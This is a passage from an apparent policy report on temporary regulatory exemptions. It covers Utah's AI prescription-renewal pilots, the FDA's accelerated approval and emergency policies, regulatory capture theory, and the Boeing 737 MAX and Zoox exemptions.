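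If the office asks patients why they decline, it will learn what stops them from sharing records but not what the software misses without those records. To measure that, a physician could review the full records of patients who do share them and count how many renewals the extra information would have changed. The count would come from real patients and wouldn't need any further waiver.

The office also read Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Under the agreement, patients were supposed to keep their legal remedies, but a court might have enforced the company's terms against them. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and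 must carry insurance or insure themselves.

For the riskier drugs, the memo proposes questions about bleeding before every refill of a blood thinner, a visit with a physician after about 90 days, and no automatic renewal of short courses of steroids. The state's published documents and the complaints about them led to most of these changes. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards were able to review the drug list and raise concerns publicly because the state had published it.

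### Legion, Nolla and the value of a pass mark

Later agreements have clearer review stages. Legion Health's software renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compares its terms with Doctronic's. Nolla Health's software, which costs $4.99 a month, goes further by diagnosing mild acne and writing the first prescription. The state approved that pilot in October 2026, and *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes its three stages of review.

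| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnoses acne and prescribes skin treatments |
| Physician reviews before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
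| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | A random monthly sample | A regular sample |
| Result needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop |

Legion's first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, and its second allows at most nine in 1,000. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both fail the first gate. But the two companies may count disagreements differently, and Legion handles a much narrower set of drugs.

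A high pass mark can also backfire. If physicians agree with each other only about nine times in ten, honest reviewers will rarely agree with any software 98% of the time. A company that employs its own reviewers then has a reason to choose lenient ones or discourage queries about borderline cases, so who does the reviewing matters more as the pass mark rises.

Nolla's gate deals with this better because it adds a second test, which is whether the software missed any hard stops. A hard stop is a fact, such as pregnancy, being under 18 or having severe acne, that requires the software to hand the patient over or turn them away. A missed hard stop is easy to define, and one is enough to block the advance. In these newer pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires two physicians to approve each early prescription and independent auditors to examine the decision logs. A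 company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which all its cases go back to full physician review.

One hundred patients is still a small number for a tool that makes a diagnosis, given that each group of Doctronic's drugs needs 250 prescriptions. The office can defend the number by arguing that acne creams seldom do lasting damage. The more serious danger is that a patient has something other than acne, and 100 patients may not include one such case.

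August AI also renews prescriptions in Utah, and Expect Fitness offers assessments and physical therapy exercises. Two of the state's health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the prescribing experiment, according to Bruce.

### The federal TEMPO pilot

Federal rules also don't let AI handle prescriptions, and Utah can't waive them, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Public Citizen notes that several legal scholars think such software is probably a medical device, which would normally need FDA review before being sold.

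The FDA also has a programme that offers enforcement discretion in exchange for data. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help people manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. The agency planned to choose about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It would not enforce certain requirements against them, including authorisation before sale, while they collected and reported data on how their devices performed in real use.

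TEMPO works alongside a Medicare payment scheme that rewards measurable improvements in patients' health. This gives it an advantage over Utah's pilots, because a change in blood pressure doesn't depend on how agreeable a company's physician is. But blood pressure can fall for many reasons, so the FDA would need data on similar patients without the device to know whether the device helped. A good average could also hide harm to a few people. Prescription software needs measures of both benefits, such as refills that arrive on time, and harms, such as refills that should never have been issued.

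### Who measures, against what, and who sees the results

Utah planned to track costs, whether patients got their refills sooner, and whether they took their medicine more reliably, according to Government Technology. But the office and Doctronic agreed to start with the main safety figures and leave most measures of benefit until later phases. That order is understandable for a safety regulator, but it means the office may have to decide whether to reduce physicians' supervision before it knows what patients gain. On its status page, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough questions about medical history.

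Measuring benefit also requires a comparison group. The people who try an AI refill service are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and some have no doctor. The office acknowledges in the May memo that it doesn't know how this self-selection affects the results. It could compare Doctronic's patients with people who asked for the same drugs through an ordinary clinic in the same month, and record how many in each group ran out of tablets.

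The software's safety also needs to be compared with that of ordinary refills. The office's best argument for the software is that ordinary refills often get little scrutiny, but the office admits that precise national figures on this are scarce. A blind review of refills from Utah clinics and from Doctronic would provide that comparison. If the clinics did worse, the medical board would have a harder time defending the old system. If they did better, the office would have good reason to keep the pilot in phase one.

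Utah publishes more than most regulators that grant exemptions. Anyone can read the agreement, the drug list, the board's complaint, the state's refusal and the memo in which the office criticises its own participant. The state has published much less about the results. To judge them, an outsider would need the number of requests in each drug group, the software version, and every hard stop the software missed. Doctronic's monthly reports contain the request counts and any complaints. These reports may be open to requests under Utah's public records law, which may be how the sample size becomes public.

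## Whether temporary permissions end: the evidence from medicine

A sunset clause is supposed to force a decision. When a temporary permission such as Doctronic's runs out, the regulator may have changed the rule so that nobody needs the permission, as the FAA is trying to do for drones. The product may now meet the rule, perhaps because the missing evidence has arrived. Or the firm may take the product off the market. Critics of exemptions expect a fourth outcome, in which nothing has been settled and the regulator extends the permission because that is easiest. Canadian regulators did this with cryptocurrency platforms.

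The best evidence on how often temporary permissions end comes from medicine. The FDA has approved some drugs on incomplete evidence since 1992, and researchers can check what happened to them.

### Approving a drug on an indirect measure

For ordinary approval, a company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, or that it improves a measure already known to predict one of these. This can take years when a disease progresses slowly, so during the AIDS epidemic the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions and offer something existing treatments don't. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as tumour shrinkage, if it is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to check whether the benefit is real, usually while it sells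 the drug.

The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails. But the approval has no expiry date, so a company that misses its trial deadline can keep selling the product until the FDA acts.

Avastin shows why the second trial matters. In 2008 the FDA gave this cancer drug accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) that one reason patients didn't live longer was that more of them died from the treatment itself.

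### How the approvals ended

In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Companies had not finished the trials for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 were between five and twelve years late. About one approval in eight had an overdue trial, and this share excludes trials that had already finished late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

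Cancer drugs can move from accelerated to regular approval without showing a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had each had at least five years for a confirmatory trial. Companies had withdrawn 22% of them, and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). The other 63%, or 29 uses, had regular approval, but only 43% of the 46, or 20 uses, had shown a clinical benefit. OncLive reports that even the 43% may be too high, because the researchers had to use earlier published data for the seven uses still in trials.

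So at least nine uses received regular approval without that evidence. This can happen because the FDA often accepts a surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial too. The agency has a case for doing so, since patients may value a delay in their cancer's growth, and a survival gain is hard to detect when patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. But patients can't tell from regular approval alone whether a drug will help them live longer.

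A long delay before regular approval is also a warning sign. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 102 confirmatory trials that led to regular approval. The median time to regular approval was 2.15 years for the 34 drugs that lengthened survival and 3.70 years for the others. Some companies may delay trials when they expect disappointing results, but the gap doesn't prove bad faith, because a drug with a large effect also produces a clear answer sooner.

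This doesn't mean that the FDA should have made everyone wait. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients who took cancer drugs under accelerated approval gained some 76,000 years of life in total, or about five months each on average. But three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gain, and only 45% of patients took a drug that lengthened survival at all. Another 17% took drugs for uses that companies later withdrew. The three big successes would justify a good deal of risk, but a regulator that could have ended the failures sooner would have kept most of the gain at a lower cost.

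Withdrawals seem to be getting faster. According to the AACR summary, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years among the drugs that Liu and colleagues studied, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a similar fall over a longer period. Some of the fall is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 can't have spent ten years on the market by 2024. The two sources differ on whether successful drugs now reach regular approval faster or more slowly.

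### The powers Congress added in 2022

When the FDA proposed to withdraw Avastin's breast cancer approval, the manufacturer appealed and kept it for another 11 months. Withdrawing Makena, a drug the FDA approved in 2011 to prevent premature birth, took longer. After a large trial found no benefit, the company resisted withdrawal for 30 months, until 2023.

The law firm Crowell reports in *New Draft Guidance From FDA* that some companies had enrolled no patients, or not even settled the design of their trial, more than a year after approval. Congress had already responded with a law in December 2022 that let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The law also created a faster withdrawal procedure and made companies report on their trials every 180 days, twice as often as before. The FDA has since said that a trial counts as under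 way if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards it and has started enrolling patients.

The FDA has used the faster procedure in one contested case. It withdrew Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, seven months after proposing to do so, down from 30 months. But the company had already stopped selling the drug in the United States, so no patients stood to lose their treatment.

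Withdrawals have become more common, but the rise began before the new law. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report six withdrawals of cancer uses from 1999 to 2021 and 25 since. By the inspector general's count, half of all withdrawals since 1992 had come after January 2021, and in most cases the FDA asked and the company agreed. Companies may agree more readily now that refusing delays a withdrawal for less time, but the totals can't show whether they do.

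The law also leaves the decision to the FDA, which doesn't always want to use its powers. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, a drug from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in which the body lacks a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal dystrophin level to be likely to benefit, but patients in the trials reached less than 1%. Sarepta missed the deadline for its confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published trials of two similar drugs, which did no better than placebo at preserving the ability to climb stairs, and it still plans to ask for full approval. Exondys 51 is a clear case of renewal by default, because it has stayed on the market for ten years without anyone having to renew its approval.

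### Seven weeks of unreviewed antibody tests

The FDA can reverse itself much faster than that. During a declared emergency it can grant an emergency use authorization, which lets a company sell a product temporarily if it "may be effective", its benefits outweigh its risks and there is no adequate approved alternative. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic the agency went further for antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection. On 16 March 2020 it said it would use enforcement discretion to let companies sell tests they had validated themselves, without an FDA review of the data, as long as they notified the agency.

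The number of antibody tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 a month later, according to MD+DI, a trade publication on medical devices. Some came from companies that also marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes how Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests advertised as 97% specific, meaning that 97% of people who had never had the virus would test negative. The true figure was close to 20%, so about four in five uninfected people would have tested positive.

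Independent laboratories found less extreme but still wide variation. *Twelve lateral flow immunoassays (LFAs) to detect SARS-CoV-2 antibodies* reports specificities from 74.3% to 99.1%. Fischer, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Commercial Rapid Lateral Flow Tests*, found that some of the tests that were best at detecting infection were poor at ruling it out.

Small differences in specificity matter a lot when few people have had a disease. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have been infected. An antibody test that detects 90% of them and correctly gives 95% of the rest a negative result will produce 45 true positives and about 48 false positives. More than half the positive results would be false, at a time when politicians were talking about antibodies as a way back to normal life.

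On 4 May, seven weeks into the policy and after an inquiry by a congressional committee, the FDA gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorization and submit their data. It also set minimum scores of 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, two agency officials, Shah and Shuren, defended the March policy as right for its moment. The National Cancer Institute had begun testing the kits, which Fierce Biotech reports was the first time the government had evaluated a diagnostic product itself to help FDA reviewers. By April 2021 the agency had authorized 75 tests and barred 240 from distribution, but it never recalled the barred tests already sold.

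In 2021 Shuren and his colleague Timothy Stenzel called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have let companies sell the tests without review. CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) reported their conclusion that this must not happen again.

The policy let in so many bad products that it is a weak argument for relief from the rules, but it ended unusually well. The FDA had a list of the companies because they had to notify it. A government laboratory could check the tests without relying on the sellers. Buyers who lost one brand could use another, so nobody depended on any particular test.

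### Half a century of laboratory tests

Laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, had none of those advantages. After Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, the agency treated these tests as devices but chose not to enforce most of the rules against their makers, because the tests were mostly simple, made in small numbers and used by local doctors who knew the patient. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) says this discretion "developed as a matter of practice," so it had no end date, and the laboratories had no duty to report to the agency in return.

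The tests then changed, but the policy did not. Large companies began to run them in huge volumes for patients across the country, using complex software to diagnose cancer or heart disease. The FDA could not say how many there were, because laboratories didn't have to list them. When manufacturers' reports showed that high doses of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, distorted some blood test results, the agency got the companies in its database to redesign their tests. It could not tell which laboratories' tests had the same fault.

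In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out its enforcement discretion for laboratory-developed tests. It estimated annual benefits of $3.5 billion and annual costs of $1.3 billion, with a wide range around each figure. It still planned to enforce the requirements less strictly for tests already on sale, because patients relied on them.

Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, holding that the FDA had exceeded its authority. The agency did not appeal, and that September it restored the old text, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood and biotherapies, had opposed the rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories and harm patient care. That concern is reasonable, and laboratories do undergo federal inspections, though these focus more on how a laboratory works than on how it designed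 a test.

The judge also remarked that the FDA had "occasionally claimed authority" over these tests for decades but had failed to act on it until 2024. CSPI (2025), a consumer group, says this is untrue. The ruling rested on what the law allows, so earlier enforcement might not have saved the rule. But an agency that has left an industry alone for 49 years has to defend its authority against people who built their businesses assuming it wouldn't use it.

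### Why end dates give way

Supporters of waivers say that officials have an incentive to be too cautious before they approve a product. Once people are using it, officials have an incentive to be too lenient. In 2025, after several patients had died of liver failure following treatment with Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping it. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency soon relented for patients who could still walk. Those parents knew what they were losing, whereas a woman whose baby came early despite Makena could not have known that the drug had done nothing for her.

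A drug also becomes harder to test once it is on sale, because few patients will join a trial in which they may get a placebo if their own doctor can prescribe the drug. The company runs the trial and earns money from sales while it lasts, so it has little incentive to hurry. Patients in the trial have a safety board monitoring the interim results, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that people taking the same drug outside it have no such protection.

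AI products could repeat this pattern. Utah patients without a regular doctor may come to rely on software for their refills. If the state ended the pilot, they would complain at once, whereas a patient who stayed too long on an outdated drug might never know it. A software company also holds the logs of what its product did.

### Four ways to make an end date bind

The simplest remedy is to let the permission lapse automatically, but a fixed deadline can end it too early. About half of all accelerated drug approvals from 1992 to 2021 became regular ones, after a median of 3.2 years, so a strict three-year limit would have cut off most of the drugs that eventually succeeded. Renewable limits avoid this, but they can again allow a temporary permission to last for years. The EU's conditional approvals last one year at a time. Translarna, another Duchenne drug, got one in 2014, and the European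 Commission kept renewing it. The EU's expert committee advised against another renewal in 2023, but the Commission sent the matter back for reconsideration, and the drug did not lose its approval until March 2025.

An end date therefore works better if it is based on the evidence the regulator needs. As calculated in the discussion of caps, a full fleet of 2,500 robotaxis needs about 19 months to show that it injures 20% fewer people than human drivers do. Zoox had 105 cars when its two-year exemption began, so the exemption is long enough for that only if the company expands its fleet quickly. Two years is far too short to compare deaths. NHTSA could set the end date by miles driven, with a calendar limit in case the fleet never reaches that mileage.

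Starting the study before launch deals with the shortage of volunteers. Manufacturers and insurers, who rarely agree, both like the FDA's new requirement to do so, but the agency has already made an exception. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. The company had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval, and it had until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. Small AI firms will ask for similar exceptions, but their studies should be cheaper. Utah, for example, could have started recording how ordinary clinics handle refills before any patient used Doctronic's software.

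The burden of proof probably matters most. With Avastin and Makena, the FDA had to prove its case before sales stopped. With the antibody tests, it told companies to produce their data within ten business days. A regulator could do the same for AI by writing the required result into the agreement and letting the permission lapse if the firm doesn't deliver it. That would be harsh on a firm that had applied on time but was waiting for a slow agency. The regulator could let such a firm keep its existing users but take on no new ones until the decision, so that the firm would still have a reason to avoid delay and no existing user would lose access.

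A funded exit plan makes it easier for the regulator to end a temporary permission. Firms in the FCA's sandbox already need an exit plan. For software that renews prescriptions, the firm could pay for a final supply of tablets and a visit to a clinician, and hand over the patient's records. It should set the money aside at the start, because a firm whose product has just failed may not have any. This is the least tested of the four remedies, and it is less useful for products such as robotaxis, whose passengers can call a taxi instead.

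### The end dates now set for AI

Most of the time limits for AI leave the burden somewhere other than on the firm.

| Permission | First term | What it takes to continue | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic in Utah | 12 months | A decision by the state's AI office | 24 months under the signed agreement |
| EU live tests of high-risk AI outside a sandbox | 6 months | The firm notifies the authority and explains why it needs more time | 12 months |
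| Zoox's exemption | Two years | A new application to NHTSA | No limit on renewals |
| Federal exemptions for driverless trucks | Up to five years | A new finding of equal safety | No limit on renewals |
| SANDBOX Act waivers, if enacted | Two years | The director must renew unless circumstances have materially changed or the firm is in uncorrected breach | Ten years |

Utah's arrangement is the strictest on paper, because an extension needs approval and either side can end the pilot at any time. But Doctronic doesn't have to reach any particular result to get the extension. The European limit is firm even though the extension is easy to get, because a test that can't run beyond a year gives people little time to come to depend on it.

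Zoox's exemption could last beyond its end date. Under NHTSA's rules, if a firm applies for renewal at least 60 days before its exemption ends, the exemption stays in force until the agency decides. This fairly protects firms from agency delays, but NHTSA took eleven months to decide the first application, and a late decision on the second would keep the cars on the road without anyone having judged their record. The agency could prevent this by stating now what the monthly reports must show by early 2028.

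The SANDBOX Act would give firms more leeway than any of the medical regimes did. Accelerated approval requires a company to run a trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. Under the bill, a firm that kept to its agreement could renew its waiver four times without showing that its product was as safe as the waived rule required, unless the original agreement included that test.

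## Whether exemptions end up serving the firms that ask for them

A firm gains when a regulator keeps renewing its permission even though nobody has proved the benefits. From outside, this could be regulatory capture, but it could also be an overworked agency or one that patients have pleaded with not to act. Critics of exemptions usually offer too little evidence to tell these explanations apart, and most of the good evidence comes from the regulation of aircraft and drugs, not AI.

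### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves, and that it mainly benefits them. The state's power is worth having because it can forbid and compel. A few firms with a lot at stake will work harder to steer that power than millions of customers who each lose a little. Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people have associated it with him ever since.

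Stigler was mostly thinking of rules that keep competitors out. An exemption from a safety rule can also hold back competitors, even though it weakens the rule, because it frees one firm while its rivals still have to comply.

Stigler also thought that anyone could work out what a regulation was really for by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They want three things before anyone calls a decision captured:

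- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show that it is wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- proof that the industry intended the shift and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The two methods give different answers about the British sandbox. The firms gained funding, while Allen's article in the Georgetown journal found almost no hard evidence of gains for the public. Stigler would have inferred from this that the sandbox existed to serve the firms. Carpenter and Moss would ask what the firms did to bring that about, and nobody seems to have shown that they did more than apply. A minister had openly asked for a programme that would help their industry.

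Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, cites a footnote in which they concede that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. The closest case they find is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which American airlines could enter which routes. The public interest is the hardest part of the standard to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers could base the definition on the statutes Congress has passed. This works better for exemptions than for most regulation, since the law often states what an exempted product has to achieve.

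Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is much rarer. Finding weak capture in an exemption programme is therefore a reason to repair the programme, but not necessarily to close it.

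### Why exemption programmes are vulnerable

An ordinary rule covers a whole industry, so competing firms, unions and consumer groups all argue about it. An exemption is closer to a private negotiation. One firm spends months with a few officials, who learn how the product works from the engineers who built it. Even without bribes or favors, the officials may come to share the engineers' view of which risks are serious.

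Officials also depend on the firm's data. For example, Doctronic's own physicians judged its software's renewals. An official who has only the firm's figures can dispute their interpretation but can't easily find out whether anything is missing.

A state that announces the country's first AI prescribing pilot also puts its own reputation behind the product, and stopping the pilot would look like the state's failure as well as the company's. A sandbox needs participants to justify its existence, so when Arizona's had only one, the office running it had an obvious reason to keep that firm happy. Nobody has measured how much these incentives change officials' decisions, so they are reasons to look for capture, not evidence of it.

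### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), attributed the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture".

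For more than 50 years, the FAA has authorised manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

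Four of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, and FAA rules didn't require them to.

The cockpit alerts come closer to an exemption. Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 dates from 1967, but a heavily changed version has to meet current standards unless the maker shows, among other possible grounds, that this would be impractical. In June 2012 Boeing staff prepared a presentation on how to get such an exception. They planned to work with the finance department on "how to structure our cost story" and wanted the agreement of the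 Boeing employees who represented the FAA. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument. Some experts think a modern alert system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

Congress then tried to close this route. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took up a bipartisan bill in September 2020 (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). The law passed that December barred the FAA from approving airliners without modern alerts, starting two years later. As the deadline approached, the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still waiting for approval. Boeing argued that pilots who move between 737s are safer if the cockpits match, and warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of the victims objected. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for both versions in a spending bill, on condition that Boeing add other safety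 improvements across the MAX fleet.

Boeing also asked the FAA for an exemption for the MAX 7. The system that keeps ice off its engines could overheat the engine inlet if pilots left it running in dry air, and pieces might then break off. Boeing wanted to deliver the aircraft while it designed a fix, with pilots instructed to switch the system off in time. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. Senator Tammy Duckworth urged the FAA to refuse the exemption, and Boeing withdrew its request at the end of the month.

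Only some of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test. The best candidates are the disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In both, FAA specialists judged a Boeing design unsafe and in breach of the rules, and managers overruled them after Boeing objected. Each case therefore had a legal standard, a departure from it and a company pressing for the departure. However, the account comes from one party's staff, who relied partly on officials who had been overruled.

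In the cockpit alerts case, Boeing's own slides show its intent. A shift away from the public interest is harder to show, because the rule allowed exceptions for impractical changes. The growth in delegation is even weaker evidence, since Congress had authorised delegation and the FAA had few staff.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software. Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, but an agency that depends on a firm for its information is much easier to deceive.

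The 2022 vote shows a problem with Carpenter's idea of defining the public interest by statute. Boeing openly asked for the change and got most of what it wanted, but if the public interest is whatever Congress has enacted, Congress can't have acted against it. The SANDBOX Act would raise the same problem, because a director who waived rules in order to develop AI would be carrying out the statute.

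Boeing's request for a MAX 7 exemption was not a case of regulatory capture, because it failed. But it failed after a frightening accident and a senator's public objection, so it is weak evidence of how the FAA would have handled the request without them.

### Drug deadlines and reviewers' next jobs

Drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992, and in return the agency works to deadlines. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The FDA is not legally required to meet the deadlines, but Congress considers its record of meeting them when renewing its power to collect fees.

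Carpenter, the same political scientist, led a 2008 study of whether the deadlines caused hasty decisions. It covered the 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004, of which the FDA had approved 97 within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest. That is about 14 drugs against six or seven, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other would change the result a good deal.

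The FDA disputed which drugs Carpenter's team had counted as approved near the deadline. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers. One of its officials said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, whereas Carpenter's team had put fewer than a third in that group. The agency's own count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Withdrawals are rarer than safety problems in general, so a count of withdrawals alone is less likely to reveal a difference.

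That July the researchers corrected errors that the FDA had found, but said the agency's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, with a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. The researchers stood by their conclusion.

If the study is right, it shows that deadlines have a downside, but not that companies captured the agency. Patients as well as companies wanted faster reviews, and tired officials can make worse decisions without any company influencing them. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug division, replied that the agency could always refuse a drug that wasn't ready. Officials would have less room to refuse under the SANDBOX Act or in the AI labs for banks, where missing a deadline could amount to approval.

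The other suspicion is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. In 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of FDA cancer drug reviewers and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This is weak evidence of capture, because a specialist in cancer drugs has few other places to work and Bien and Prasad didn't compare the reviewers' decisions. A company might also prefer to hire the toughest reviewer it has faced, since that person knows what the agency will object to.

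A 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners who later joined a firm had been more generous to that firm's applications than to others. Patents aren't safety approvals, but researchers could use the same approach to compare how officials at NHTSA or in Utah treated their future employers with how they treated other applicants, once enough of those officials have left.

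People also move from industry to the regulator. Ali Bahrami ran the FAA office in charge of certifying the 787, then worked for the Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, and returned to the FAA in 2017 to head aviation safety. It is suspected, but not established, that his career influenced particular decisions on the 737 MAX.

### Strict rules have beneficiaries too

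Refusing every exemption would also favour some firms over others. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, reports the view of Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory of regulation. He argues that large companies can afford the FDA's trials much more easily than small innovators can, and that the paperwork after the 2010 banking reforms led many small banks to close. He thinks rules can favour large firms in this way even when they do more good than harm.

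A safety rule can protect both the public and incumbent firms. Carpenter and Moss discuss a rule on cotton dust that large firms stopped trying to change once they had paid to comply with it. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss think inertia or public support could explain the rule's survival equally well, so their stricter test for regulatory capture also protects rules from hasty accusations.

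The British sandbox seems to have favoured newcomers. The FCA counted a large compliance staff against an applicant, and young firms gained the most funding. In Utah, most of the companies with AI agreements are start-ups. But a programme's entry rules can instead favour established firms. The AI labs for banks would be closed to a start-up until it had the licence that established banks already have. Even an open process is expensive. Zoox, which had Amazon's money, spent eleven months on its federal application, and a small maker might have run out of money in that time.

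Regulators have also refused firms or tightened terms often enough to rule out regulatory capture as extensive as Stigler described. The FDA barred 240 antibody tests, the trucking regulator turned down Aurora and Waymo, and Utah's office tightened Doctronic's terms after the launch and published a memo criticising the company.

### Applying the test to AI

The three AI cases with the fullest public record fit the test unevenly.

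| Decision | Measure of the public interest | Shift away from it | The firm's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox's federal exemption | Overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant car | None shown for the equipment; nobody could measure the driving | Argued its case in a public docket, with some parts confidential |
| Doctronic's agreement with Utah | Two aims, to protect the public and to foster innovation | Arguable, since the agreement set no pass mark | Drafted the steps its own software must follow |
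| Warning lights on driverless trucks | Safety at least equal to that of roadside triangles | Possible, since the regulator refused in 2024 and agreed by 2026 | Aurora kept asking after the refusal |

In the truck case, the regulator may have reversed its refusal because it had since received good tests of the lights. If it received nothing new, the most likely explanation is the change of administration in January 2025. A new government may legitimately take a different view of risk, but the law still required the exemption to pass the equivalence test.

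The most direct accusation of capture concerns the Zoox exemption. Tosin Akintola argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally favors fewer rules, that Zoox now has all the advantages of incumbency and that this could lead to regulatory capture. He pointed to NHTSA's promise that its oversight would "evolve as Zoox's technology advances." He also called Zoox the first and only driverless-car company with a commercial exemption, although Nuro had obtained one for its delivery vehicle in 2020.

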